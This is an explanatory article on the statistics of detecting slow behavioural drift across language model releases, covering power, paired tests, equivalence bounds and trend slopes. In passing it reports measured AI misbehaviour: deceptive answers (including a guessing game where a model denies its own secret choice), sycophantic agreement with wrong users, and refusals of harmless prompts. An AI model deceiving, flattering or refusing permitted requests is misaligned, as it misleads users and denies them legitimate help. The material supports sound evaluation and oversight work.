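# Statistical power to detect slow behavioural drift across successive versions of a language model

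## What drift across versions is, and the statistics needed to detect it

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers release a new version every few weeks or months, and each can differ from the last in behaviour as well as ability. It may agree with users a little more readily, refuse a few more requests, or mislead people slightly more often. Behavioural drift is a change of this kind that accumulates in one direction over several versions.

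Drift is hard to detect because the change between successive versions can be smaller than the test's error. Whether a test can still detect drift depends on its statistical power, which is the probability that it detects a change of a stated size when the change is real. Medical researchers calculate the power of a trial before they recruit patients, and the same calculation applies to a set of test prompts.

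### Releases, snapshots and aliases

A release is a dated version of a model that its developer has made available with fixed weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output. Engineers call these fixed weights a snapshot. According to Anthropic's guide *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID permanently refers to one snapshot, and an updated version always gets a new ID.

An alias is a service name that stays the same when the provider points it at a new version. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions behind the alias "chat-latest" on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. Anyone who tested "chat-latest" every week over those months would have a single series of results from at least four different models.

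A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. Anthropic warns that changes to the systems around a model, such as its safety classifiers and sampling logic, can occasionally alter what users see. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations, but did not change the models' names. A tester therefore needs to log the date of each test along with the model's name.

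### From a behaviour to a rate

A behaviour rate is the share of test responses that show a given behaviour. An item is a single test question or scenario, and a run is one complete pass of a model through a set of items.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measures it as the share of multiple-choice questions on which a user's wrong opinion changes the model's answer, counting only questions that the model otherwise answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped.

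Refusals are simpler to count. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that accompanies a model), the model declined 0.09% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects when developers accessed it directly.

Deception is harder to measure, because the tester has to know that the model is contradicting something it has already settled on. *Lying to Win* (2026) used a guessing game in which the model picks a secret object. The testers copied the conversation at one point and, in each copy, asked whether a different remaining object was the secret one. If the model answers "no" in every copy, it has denied its own choice and the game scores 1; otherwise it scores 0. The deception rate is the average score over many games.

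Each of these rates depends on the test conditions as well as the model. On Anthropic's consumer site, where a standing set of instructions precedes each conversation, Claude Opus 5 declined 0.47% of the harmless prompts, about five times as many. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a set of software-development scenarios, GPT-5.5 gave actively deceptive answers 2.5% of the time under neutral prompts and 55% of the time under pressure. Wording alone can also change a rate. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured how much more often a model abandoned its verdict when a user's follow-up line was present than when it was deleted. For gpt-5-mini, the difference was 38.1 percentage points when the user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, and 4.7 when the user mildly disputed the answer without stating one.

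Rewording the prompts between releases can produce apparent drift larger than any real drift. Comparisons over time are meaningful only if the items, settings and scoring stay the same.

### Four patterns of change

Suppose those things do stay fixed and, for now, that a tester could measure the true sycophancy rate of eight successive releases without error. The numbers below are invented.

| Pattern | Sycophancy rate in releases 1 to 8 (%) |
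|---|---|
| Steady drift | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27 |
| Step change | 20, 20, 20, 20, 27, 27, 27, 27 |
| Rise that reverses | 20, 22, 25, 27, 27, 25, 22, 20 |
| Random scatter | 20, 24, 19, 23, 18, 22, 19, 23 |

In a steady drift, no single release is responsible for the change, and each step of 1 point is too small to stand out to someone comparing adjacent releases. A step change happens between two adjacent releases and then persists, so an investigator can look for its cause in whatever the developer altered before release 5. Both series end 7 points above where they began, so comparing the first release with the last cannot distinguish them. Fitting a straight line doesn't distinguish them reliably either, because the line climbs by 1 point per release for the steady drift and by 1.3 for the step change, giving the series with no gradual movement the steeper trend.

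When sycophancy rises and then falls back, the same two methods make the opposite error and miss the change. The first and last releases match and the fitted line is flat, even though the middle releases were noticeably more sycophantic to the people who used them.

The trend line through the scatter is also flat, but a tester who compared only releases 5 and 8 would report a 5-point rise. Such fluctuations may be real differences between releases that form no long-term trend (between-release scatter). If so, testing with more prompts will not remove them.

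### What 200 prompts can and cannot show

Real testers do not see true rates. Say a tester puts 200 prompts to a release and finds 40 sycophantic answers, or 20%. Another 200 prompts of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different figure. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate like this one and the value that unlimited testing would give. For a simple average it is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by the square root of their number. When each result is a yes or a no, and the share of yeses is *p*, that comes to

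standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval reaches about two standard errors either way, here from 14.5% to 25.5%.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's performance on the particular questions in a test from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The formula above estimates the uncertainty for the wider universe, which is normally what people care about, but overstates it for the fixed list of 200. Repeating each of the 200 prompts five times makes the estimate somewhat steadier, but not as steady as asking 1,000 different questions would, because the repeats add no new questions.

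Suppose the next release is tested on a separate set of 200 prompts and scores 24% for sycophancy. Both scores have sampling error, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.8² + 3.0²), or about 4.1 points. The observed rise of 4 points is no larger than this, so it is not clear evidence that sycophancy has risen.

The tester chooses a significance level, which is the rate of false alarms they will tolerate when nothing has changed. At the conventional two-sided 5% level, a difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. That is roughly 8 points here, so the 4-point rise is well below the threshold.

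Setting the threshold at 8 points does not mean that the test reliably finds 8-point changes, though people often read it that way. If the true rise were exactly 8 points, the observed rise would land above the threshold about half the time and below it about half the time, so the power would be only about 50%. For 80% power, the true change has to clear the threshold by a further 0.84 standard errors. The smallest change that a test detects with stated power is its minimum detectable effect, and at these settings it is

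minimum detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error of the difference = 2.8 × standard error of the difference.

(This 2.8 is a multiplier, unrelated to the 2.8 points above.) With 200 prompts per release, the result is about 12 points after allowing for the extra noise at higher rates. Sycophancy would therefore have to rise from 20% to about 32% in a single release for this test to detect the change reliably. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) has the same number of items per group and reports its minimum detectable change on a different scale. Converted for a starting rate of 20%, that minimum is also a rise to about 32%.

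Smaller changes usually go undetected. A true rise of 4 points gives a significant result about 16% of the time. A true rise of 1 point, the size of each step in the steady drift above, gives one about 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected by chance. A tester who compares each release only with the one before could miss that drift for years.

Comparing distant releases makes drift easier to detect, because the change accumulates while the error of the comparison stays about the same. Between releases 1 and 8, the drift is 7 points and the power rises to nearly 40%. The gap would reach 12 points at about the thirteenth release. These estimates are optimistic because they count only the error from sampling prompts. A larger set of prompts would make the drift detectable sooner, as would a paired comparison, which compares the two releases on each item.

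### Why "no significant change" is not "no change"

The tester who saw 20% and then 24% might well write that sycophancy "did not change significantly", and readers will tend to take this to mean that it did not change. Halsey notes in *Saying 'no' with confidence* (2025) that around half of scientific papers make the same mistake, reporting non-significant results as if they showed no effect. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (2026) that such a result can arise because there is no meaningful difference, or because there is one and the data are too few or too variable to reveal it. The significance test alone cannot distinguish between these two cases.

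Stating the minimum detectable effect next to the result is a good start. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a paper on stored memories passed from one language model to another, reports a non-significant difference of 0.009 on its measure and adds that the experiment could reliably have detected only differences of about 0.033 or more. Detecting a difference as small as the one observed would have taken 10 to 15 times as much data. Similarly, Huang and Zhang label an effect "unresolved" rather than absent when its interval includes zero.

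An equivalence bound lets a tester go further and claim that a change is small. The bound limits how large a missed change could be, and the tester sets it before looking at the data by deciding what size of change would matter. In a well-known example from drug regulation, two versions of a medicine count as equivalent when the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between them lies within 0.80 to 1.25. Testing for equivalence takes two tests, one to rule out a rise larger than the bound and one to rule out an equally large fall. If both succeed at the 5% level, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference fits inside the bounds, the tester can call the two releases equivalent within that limit. Someone who worries only about rises can skip the test for falls, an option that Lakens describes in *Equivalence Tests* (2017).

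With an equivalence bound of 5 points either way, consider the two releases at 20% and 24%. The 90% interval for their difference runs from about −3 to +11 points. It contains zero, so the rise is not significant, but it also extends past 5, so equivalence is not established either. The 200 prompts did not settle the question. If a tester instead uses 2,000 prompts per release and finds 20% and 21%, the difference is still not significant, but the interval runs from about −1 to +3 points. The tester can then conclude that any change is smaller than 5 points.

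Even if both releases had scored exactly 20% on 200 prompts each, the interval for the difference between them would extend 6.6 points in both directions, so the result could not exclude a 5-point change.

Small changes can add up to a large drift even when each is within the permitted bound. If each release in a series of eight stays within 5 points of the one before, the rate can still rise by 35 points from the first to the last. A developer could truthfully certify every release as equivalent to its predecessor while the model changed substantially. Bounding the total change requires comparing each new release with a fixed earlier one.

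Whether a test detects drift depends on the size of the change, the number of releases, the time they span, and the noise. The number of releases and the time span matter separately because releases are unevenly spaced. OpenAI released four models in its Sol line between 9 July and 17 November 2026, with gaps of eleven weeks, one week and seven weeks, so drift per release and drift per month can look quite different in the same data.

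Some of the noise comes from the choice of prompts, and some from the model's randomness in choosing words. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of governments, warns that outputs still vary when that randomness is set to its minimum, for instance because of how the provider batches requests. When another language model scores the answers, its inconsistencies add more noise. The 2.8 points in the example reflect a single round of answers to 200 prompts and exclude any error that the scorer repeats on every answer.

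## How many prompts it takes to compare two releases

If a behaviour starts at a 20% rate, a tester using 200 prompts per release can reliably detect only a rise of about 12 percentage points or more. Most changes that would worry a developer are smaller than that. The tester can use the same calculation to find how many prompts a smaller change requires.

A comparison has 80% power when the true change equals 2.8 standard errors of the difference. Suppose each release answers its own separate set of *n* prompts, and call their true behaviour rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The standard error of the difference is then √([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*). Setting the change equal to 2.8 times this, squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives

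*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

prompts per release. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², so the 5% significance level and the 80% power are already built in.

Say a model refuses 10% of some class of borderline requests and its successor refuses 12%. The bracketed term is 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so the tester needs about 3,800 prompts for each release, or 7,700 responses in all. If the successor refuses 15% instead, about 680 prompts per release are enough. Because the formula divides by the squared difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed.

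Textbooks give slightly different versions of this formula. The one in *Statistical primer*, a 2018 guide to sample-size calculations, averages the two rates in one of its terms, which changes the answer for the 12% case by fewer than ten prompts. A tester who cares only about rises can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.64 and reduces the number of prompts needed by about a fifth, but then no fall, however large, can count as a finding.

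The formula requires a target change to detect, which no statistical rule can determine. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises choosing, before the test, the smallest change that would alter a decision. For refusals, that might be the smallest rise that would make the developer delay or retrain a release.

### Asking both releases the same questions

Much of the noise in the 3,800-prompt design comes from giving the two releases different prompts, because one set may happen to contain more requests that any model would refuse. A paired comparison removes this problem by putting the same items to both. Here is an invented result for 1,200 items, with refusal rates of exactly 10% and 12%:

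| | New release refuses | New release answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Old release refuses** | 96 | 24 |
| **Old release answers** | 48 | 1,032 |

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the 72 items on which the releases disagree, because the 1,128 on which they agree can't show which release refuses more. If the refusal rate had not changed, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is the difference between the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, divided by the square root of their total. Here it is (48 − 24) / √72 ≈ 2.83, well above the 1.96 needed for significance.

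To find the sample size, score each item +1 if only the new release refuses, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the change in the refusal rate, *δ*. The average squared score is the share of items on which the releases disagree, *d*. The variance of the scores is therefore *d* − *δ*², and the number of items is

*n* = 7.84 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

If the two releases disagree on 6% of prompts and the rise is 2 points, *n* is about 1,200 prompts. Detecting that rise takes about 2,300 responses, compared with 7,700 when each release is given separate prompts.

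When the change is small, *δ*² hardly matters and the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 × √(*d* / *n*). *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) applies this to two versions of a video question-answering system. Of 200 items, 18 were answered correctly only by one version and 17 only by the other. The scores were half a point apart, but the comparison could reliably have detected only a gap of 8.3 points or more.

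The number of items needed depends on the disagreement rate *d*, which the tester does not know in advance. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives limits on *d* for medical tests. It cannot be smaller than the change itself, and it equals *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 2*p*₁*p*₂ if the two sets of answers are unrelated. For a rise in refusals from 10% to 12%, the range is 2% to 19.6%. At 19.6%, the paired formula again gives 3,800 items, so pairing does not reduce the number needed. At 2%, where every disagreement is a new refusal, about 400 items are enough.

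Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five open models on four ability benchmarks. Across 40 comparisons, pairing cut the required number of items by a median factor of 2.15, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Successive releases from one developer might agree more often than these five models did, but a tester should check this on a pilot run. Kotawala also tested the paired formula by drawing repeated samples of the size it prescribed from three of the comparisons. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples, close to the intended 80%.

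A shortcut for paired designs is to calculate how many items an unpaired design would need and multiply by 1 − *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two releases' answers. This works only if the unpaired formula includes the variance of both releases. In Kotawala's example, comparing 65% with 60% at a correlation of 0.3 takes 1,028 items. Using only one release's variance gives 515, which is too few.

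A very small test can't reliably detect small gaps between systems, even when the systems agree on most items. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has a 322-item test set on which its top five systems disagree only 3.6% of the time on average. At the stricter 1% significance level, the smallest gap it can reliably detect among them is 3.6 points, which is larger than the 2.8-point gap between the best and worst of the five.

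McNemar's test comes in several versions that differ in power. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the ordinary version above and the "mid-*p*" version have similar power, while the exact conditional test and the version with a continuity correction have considerably less. The mid-*p* version uses exact coin-toss probabilities but counts only half the probability of the observed result, which makes it less conservative. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, the loss of power was about 3 percentage points.

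### How weak tests exaggerate what they find

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) examined 57 published claims that a new model had beaten the previous best on GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. They estimated that only 46% of the claims came from comparisons with adequate power. On the three smallest test sets, the typical claimed improvement was well below the minimum detectable effect. For example, MRPC has 1,725 items and a minimum detectable effect of about 1.6 points, but the average claimed gain was 0.6.

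In a worked example similar to comparing releases, two models agree on 90% of items and their scores differ by 2 points. A test with 500 items has about 25% power to detect the difference, and one with 2,000 items has nearly 80%.

A small test can miss a real change, and it also tends to exaggerate the changes it detects. When a 500-item test produces a significant result in this example, the observed difference is on average 1.9 times the true one, because only an unusually large estimate clears the threshold. With 2,000 items, the factor falls to 1.1. A developer tracking a series of releases might therefore see a significant 4-point rise in sycophancy when the true rise was 2 points. The next test is unlikely to have the same error, so it gives a lower result, which the developer mistakes for a partial fix.

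### Different items or more answers to the same ones

The formulas so far take one answer per item and do not separate the reasons why answers vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, provides a framework that does. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the items as a random sample from a wider universe of questions, as NIST does. Each item has an underlying average score, which the model would get if a tester asked it that item endlessly. Any single response differs from this average by chance. The variance of the overall score is then

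(variance of the item averages + average variance of the responses to one item) / *n*.

A sycophancy rate of 20% could mean that the model flatters the user every time on a fifth of the items and never on the others, or that it flatters with a probability of 20% on every item. One pass through the items gives the same standard error in both cases. Repeating the items adds no information in the first case, because every answer comes back unchanged, but in the second case a repeat is as informative as a new item.

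Real behaviour presumably lies in between. Asking each item *K* times divides the response part of the variance by *K* and leaves the item part unchanged. In Miller's example, the items' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the item part is 1/12 and the response part is 1/6. Two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The tester needs to average the answers to each item before computing the standard error, because counting every repeat as a separate item would make the error look far too small.

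For two releases A and B that answer the same items, Miller's sample-size formula is

*n* = 7.84 × (*ω*² + *σ*²_A / *K*_A + *σ*²_B / *K*_B) / *δ*².

Here *σ*² is each release's response variance and *K* its number of answers per item. The term *ω*² is the variance, across items, of the difference between the two releases' underlying averages. It shrinks when the releases find the same items hard, and this is where pairing helps. (Kotawala describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but it includes the pairing.)

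In Miller's worked example, both releases answer 198 items, each response variance is 1/6 and *ω*² is 1/9. Raising the number of answers per item from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. The value of *ω*² is a small slip, because Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the releases' item averages, which gives 1/12. (A correlation of one third would give 1/9.) With 1/12, the minimum detectable effects are about 12.9 and 6.8 points, and detecting a 3-point difference without response noise takes 727 items, not the 969 Miller reports. Jarmak later cites the fall from 13.2 to 7.5 as an empirical result, but Miller calculated it from made-up inputs, and the gain on a real test could be larger or smaller.

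For the same number of responses, repeating items gives less statistical power than using new ones. In this example, ten answers to each of 198 items make 1,980 responses per release. Asking 1,980 different items once each would lower the minimum detectable effect to about 4 points. Repeats make sense mainly when good items are scarce, as they are for elaborate deception scenarios.

Response noise also limits how much pairing helps. In Miller's evenly spread example, if one release answered the whole test twice, its results would differ on a third of the items. Two releases with identical behaviour would differ just as often, so frequent differences do not necessarily mean that much has changed.

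Miller advises against removing response noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For example, if a model's chance of answering true-or-false items correctly is spread evenly between one third and one, its average score is 67%. At temperature zero the model always gives its more probable answer, and the average rises to 75%. The variance between items also rises about fivefold, and repeating the items cannot reduce it. If users get the model at its normal temperature, a test at zero measures drift in behaviour they never see. For tests in which the model answers with a single word and no prior reasoning, Miller recommends using the probability the model gives to each answer, which eliminates response noise without changing the model's behaviour.

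### Items that come in families

Testers often build a large test by writing a few dozen scenarios and varying the names, the topic or the user's tone. A model that flatters the user in one variant of a scenario will probably do so in the others, so a thousand of these prompts provide less information than a thousand unrelated ones.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences. The tester adds up the items' deviations from the overall average within each family and squares each family's total. Summing those squares, dividing by *n*² and taking the square root gives the standard error. If items in a family move together, their deviations add up and the standard error grows, whereas unrelated deviations mostly cancel and give a result close to the ordinary formula's. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error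 for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On another reading test, RACE-H, the two differed by only 10%.

For planning, survey statisticians multiply the required number of items by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per family and *ρ* is now the correlation between items in the same family. With ten variants per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 items in the refusal example become about 2,300.

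*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked such predictions against a small open model's actual results on school mathematics problems built from templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the simple design effect the 100 problems from ten templates were worth about 13 independent ones. The simple formula underestimated the growth in the standard deviation by up to 21%, because the 100-template samples used up much of a limited pool of templates and so varied unusually little. A version that allowed for the limited pool was accurate to within a few per cent.

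Clustered errors also require a reasonable number of families. With ten templates in Qiu's data, intervals that ignored the templates contained the right answer only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, which is similar to clustering, raised this to 85%, still short of the intended 95%. Intervals based on an estimate of *ρ* from earlier results on other templates did better. A developer with results from several past releases already has the data for such an estimate.

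In a paired comparison, the correlation that matters is between the *changes* on related items. On MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, Kotawala found two models with neighbouring ranks that were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were treated as independent, 432 would be enough to detect the gap. But the gap was concentrated in particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the number to 13,621. A release that became more sycophantic only about medical questions would produce the same pattern. The rise would be real on the test used, but its size on another mix of topics would be hard to predict.

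### Rare behaviours

Serious misbehaviour is often rare, and the rarer a behaviour is, the more trials it takes to detect a doubling in its rate. Suppose a model deceives the user in 0.5% of test scenarios and its successor does so in 1%. The first formula gives about 4,700 independent trials per release, compared with about 200 for a doubling from 10% to 20%.

For low rates, the formula simplifies to roughly 23.5 / *p*₁ trials per release to detect a doubling. The tester therefore needs enough trials to collect about 24 events from the old release and 47 from the new one. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 declined 0.09% of harmless prompts, and detecting a doubling of that rate would require about 26,000 prompts per release.

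Pairing may not help much here. If deception occurs unpredictably, the two releases will rarely deceive on the same prompts, and the comparison will still need about 4,700 of them. If the same few scenarios trigger deception every time, pairing could reduce the number to as few as about 1,600.

Often a tester sees no events. When the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3 / *n*, known as the rule of three. So zero deceptions in 300 trials is compatible with a rate of up to 1%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a deception. If the tester sees one event, the limit rises to about 4.7 / *n*.

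A release that deceives once in 200 trials on average has a 22% chance of showing no deception in 300 independent trials. Two successive releases that both score zero may therefore have quite different rates of deception. Ten answers to each of 30 scenarios are not 300 independent trials. If the model deceives only in situations that the 30 scenarios don't include, repeating them will never reveal the deception.

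### When the usual intervals fail

Nearly all of these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against relying on the theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Because they knew the true rates, they could count how often each kind of interval contained the right value.

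With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data thousands of times, did not fix the problem. If a model never shows the behaviour during a test, the usual interval also has an estimated standard error of zero and shrinks to a point, which wrongly suggests that the result is certain.

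For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements, the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, each of which takes one or two lines of code. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate that a normal-curve test would not reject when the standard error is calculated from that rate instead of estimated from the data. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely and updates on the results. After *s* events in *n* trials, it comes from a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + *s* and 1 + *n* − *s*.

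The choice of interval hardly matters for the earlier example of 40 sycophantic answers in 200. The usual interval runs from 14.5% to 25.5% and the Wilson interval from 15.0% to 26.1%. But if the 200 prompts produce only one event, the usual interval runs from −0.5% to 1.5% and the Wilson interval from 0.1% to 2.8%. The Bayesian interval is nearly identical to the Wilson. A tester who relied on the usual interval would therefore rule out a plausible rate of 2%.

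"A few hundred items" is a rough guide at best, and Bowyer and colleagues say that no fixed cut-off exists. For uncommon behaviours, the number of events is a better guide than the number of items, so 1,000 trials with two events are effectively a small dataset. At moderate rates, the normal approximation works adequately with fairly few items. Kotawala's simulations with 500 paired items and success rates of 50% to 90% produced false-alarm rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5%.

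Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian methods for all comparisons between two models. When they simulated small tests with families of related items, even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that represented the families reached the right coverage. That model had some advantage because it made the same assumptions as the simulation that generated the data. When they repeated the comparison with mismatched starting assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones.

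### Minimum detectable effects by rate and test size

The table gives the smallest rise, in percentage points, that a comparison of two releases can detect with 80% power. In each cell, the first number is for separate sets of items and the second is for a paired comparison.

| Rate in the old release | 200 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 2,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | – | – | 1.3 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.3 |
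| 1% | – | 2.7 / 1.7 | 1.7 / 1.1 | 1.1 / 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| 5% | 7.9 / 5.2 | 4.6 / 3.1 | 3.1 / 2.1 | 2.1 / 1.5 | 1.3 / 0.9 |
| 10% | 9.9 / 6.7 | 5.9 / 4.1 | 4.1 / 2.8 | 2.8 / 2.0 | 1.7 / 1.2 |
| 20% | 12.2 / 8.4 | 7.5 / 5.2 | 5.2 / 3.7 | 3.7 / 2.6 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| 50% | 13.7 / 9.8 | 8.8 / 6.2 | 6.2 / 4.4 | 4.4 / 3.1 | 2.8 / 2.0 |

The paired figures assume that pairing halves the variance, a little less than the median saving Kotawala measured. In the refusal example with 6% disagreement, pairing cut the variance by more than half. The assumption may be optimistic for the rarest behaviours, so the unpaired figure is safer for those. A dash means the tester should expect fewer than five events from the old release, too few for the normal approximation. Every figure assumes one response per item, unrelated items and a scorer that makes no mistakes. A design effect of 2 would make each figure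 about 1.4 times as large.

The steady drift described earlier began at 20% and rose by 1 point per release, a smaller change than any in the 20% row. A tester would need about 26,000 items per release to detect one such step reliably with separate sets, or about 13,000 with a paired comparison.

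## How many releases it takes to establish a trend

A tester who can't run 13,000 items per release can instead wait for the drift to build up over several releases. But a longer series also contains between-release scatter, which the tester has to distinguish from drift.

### A straight line and two kinds of noise

The simplest model of a series treats the measured behaviour rate of release *i* as

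*y*ᵢ = *a* + *b* × *i* + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ.

Here *a* sets the starting level, and the slope *b* is the drift in percentage points per release. The term *u*ᵢ, with standard deviation τ (tau), is the between-release scatter, the distance of release *i*'s true rate above or below the line. It might come from training data that the developer used only for that release. The last term, *e*ᵢ, is the test error, and its standard deviation is the standard error (SE) from the earlier calculations.

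Together they give the typical distance of the measured points from the line:

*s* = √(τ² + SE²).

Adding prompts reduces the SE but not τ. Suppose τ is 1.6 points and the behaviour rate is around 20%. With 1,100 prompts per release, the SE is 1.2 points and *s* is 2.0. With 11,000 prompts, the SE falls to about 0.4, but *s* falls only to about 1.6, and adding more prompts can't bring it below τ.

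The usual formula may also understate the standard error. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than simple sampling theory predicts, especially when the model works as an agent.

Using the same items for every release helps here, as it did with two releases, because an unusually provocative set of prompts raises every point on the line without changing the slope. Ecologists who survey lakes or forests also choose between returning to known sites and drawing new ones. Urquhart and Kincaid (1999) found that planned return visits were far better at detecting trends than independent surveys.

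### Real differences without a trend

With enough prompts, a tester can establish beyond reasonable doubt that release 8 is more sycophantic than release 5. Scatter between releases doesn't weaken that conclusion, because the claim is only about those two models, and users of release 8 encounter the extra sycophancy whatever caused it.

"This developer's models are becoming more sycophantic" is a claim about the process that produces the models, and it implies something about release 9. To support it, the tester has to show that the rise is larger than ordinary variation between releases would produce, so τ is part of the error.

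Confusing the two claims produces false trends, and larger tests make the problem worse. Suppose eight releases have no trend and τ = 1.6. A tester who judges the slope by test error alone, at the usual 5% level, will find a "significant" trend about 24% of the time with 1,100 prompts per release and 65% of the time with 11,000. The extra prompts let the tester measure the scatter between releases more precisely, but the tester mistakes that scatter for drift.

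With standard software, it is easy to mistake the number of answers for the number of independent observations of a trend. Eight releases with 1,100 answers each make a table of 8,800 rows, and an ordinary logistic regression treats every row as independent evidence about the trend, when there are only eight independent observations, one per release.

### The standard error of a slope

The least-squares slope weights each release by its distance from the middle of the series:

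*b̂* = Σ(*i* − *ī*)*y*ᵢ / Σ(*i* − *ī*)².

If the deviations from the line are independent, with standard deviation *s*, the variance of this estimate is *s*² / Σ(*i* − *ī*)². For *n* releases numbered 1 to *n*, the sum in the denominator is *n*(*n*² − 1)/12, so

standard error of the slope = *s* × √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1))).

With eight releases the sum is 42. If *s* is 2 points, the standard error is 2/√42, or 0.31 points per release. Multiplying by 2.8, as before, gives a minimum detectable drift of 0.86 points per release. Seven releases give 1.06, so detecting a drift of 1 point per release takes eight releases. Detecting a drift of 0.5 points takes 12, and 0.25 points takes 19.

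The required number of releases grows fairly slowly as the drift gets smaller, because *n* is cubed in the formula. Halving the drift multiplies the number of releases needed by about 1.6, whereas halving the change in a two-release comparison quadruples the number of prompts needed.

The next table shows that adding prompts does little to reduce the number of releases needed to establish a trend. It assumes separate items, a rate of 20% and τ = 1.6.

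| Prompts per release | Test error (points) | *s* (points) | Releases needed for a drift of 0.5 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 1,100 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 12 |
| 11,000 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.6 | 10 |

Going from 200 prompts to 1,100 saves four releases. Going from 1,100 to 11,000 saves one.

### Sea otters and the small-sample correction

Ecologists worked this out decades ago for animal counts. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, measured both the trend and the noise as fractions of the starting count. If *r* is the change per survey and *cv* is the noise (the coefficient of variation), the rule of thumb is

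*r*²*n*³ ≥ 12 *cv*² (*z*₁ + *z*₂)²,

where the bracket is the familiar 1.96 + 0.84 for 80% power. Sycophancy that starts at 20% and rises by 1 point per release, with *s* = 2, has *r* = 0.05 and *cv* = 0.10. The rule gives *n* = 7.2, which rounds up to the same eight releases.

Gerrodette's example was the recovering sea otter population off California. Repeated flights over the same coast in the winter of 1981–82 had shown that a single aerial count had a *cv* of 0.13. With one flight a year for five years, a population growing by 10% a year would produce a significant trend 72% of the time, and two flights a year would raise that to 95%. If the population grew by 30% in total over the five surveys, one flight a year would detect the growth only 40% of the time.

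Those repeated flights measure counting error, but Gerrodette warned that this is only part of the noise, because populations also rise and fall around their trend. Insect numbers can swing with the weather from year to year, and this real variation may matter more than the counting error. Large mammals breed slowly and stay closer to their trend. Nobody can tell from first principles which of these a series of language models resembles. Running the same release several times won't settle it either, because repeated runs measure test error, not τ.

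A tester who does not know *s* must estimate it from the points themselves, which reduces power. Fitting the line means estimating two parameters, the starting level and the slope, so *n* releases leave *n* − 2 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. The significance threshold then comes from the *t* distribution, and rises from 1.96 standard errors when *s* is known to 2.45 with eight releases, 3.18 with five and 4.30 with four.

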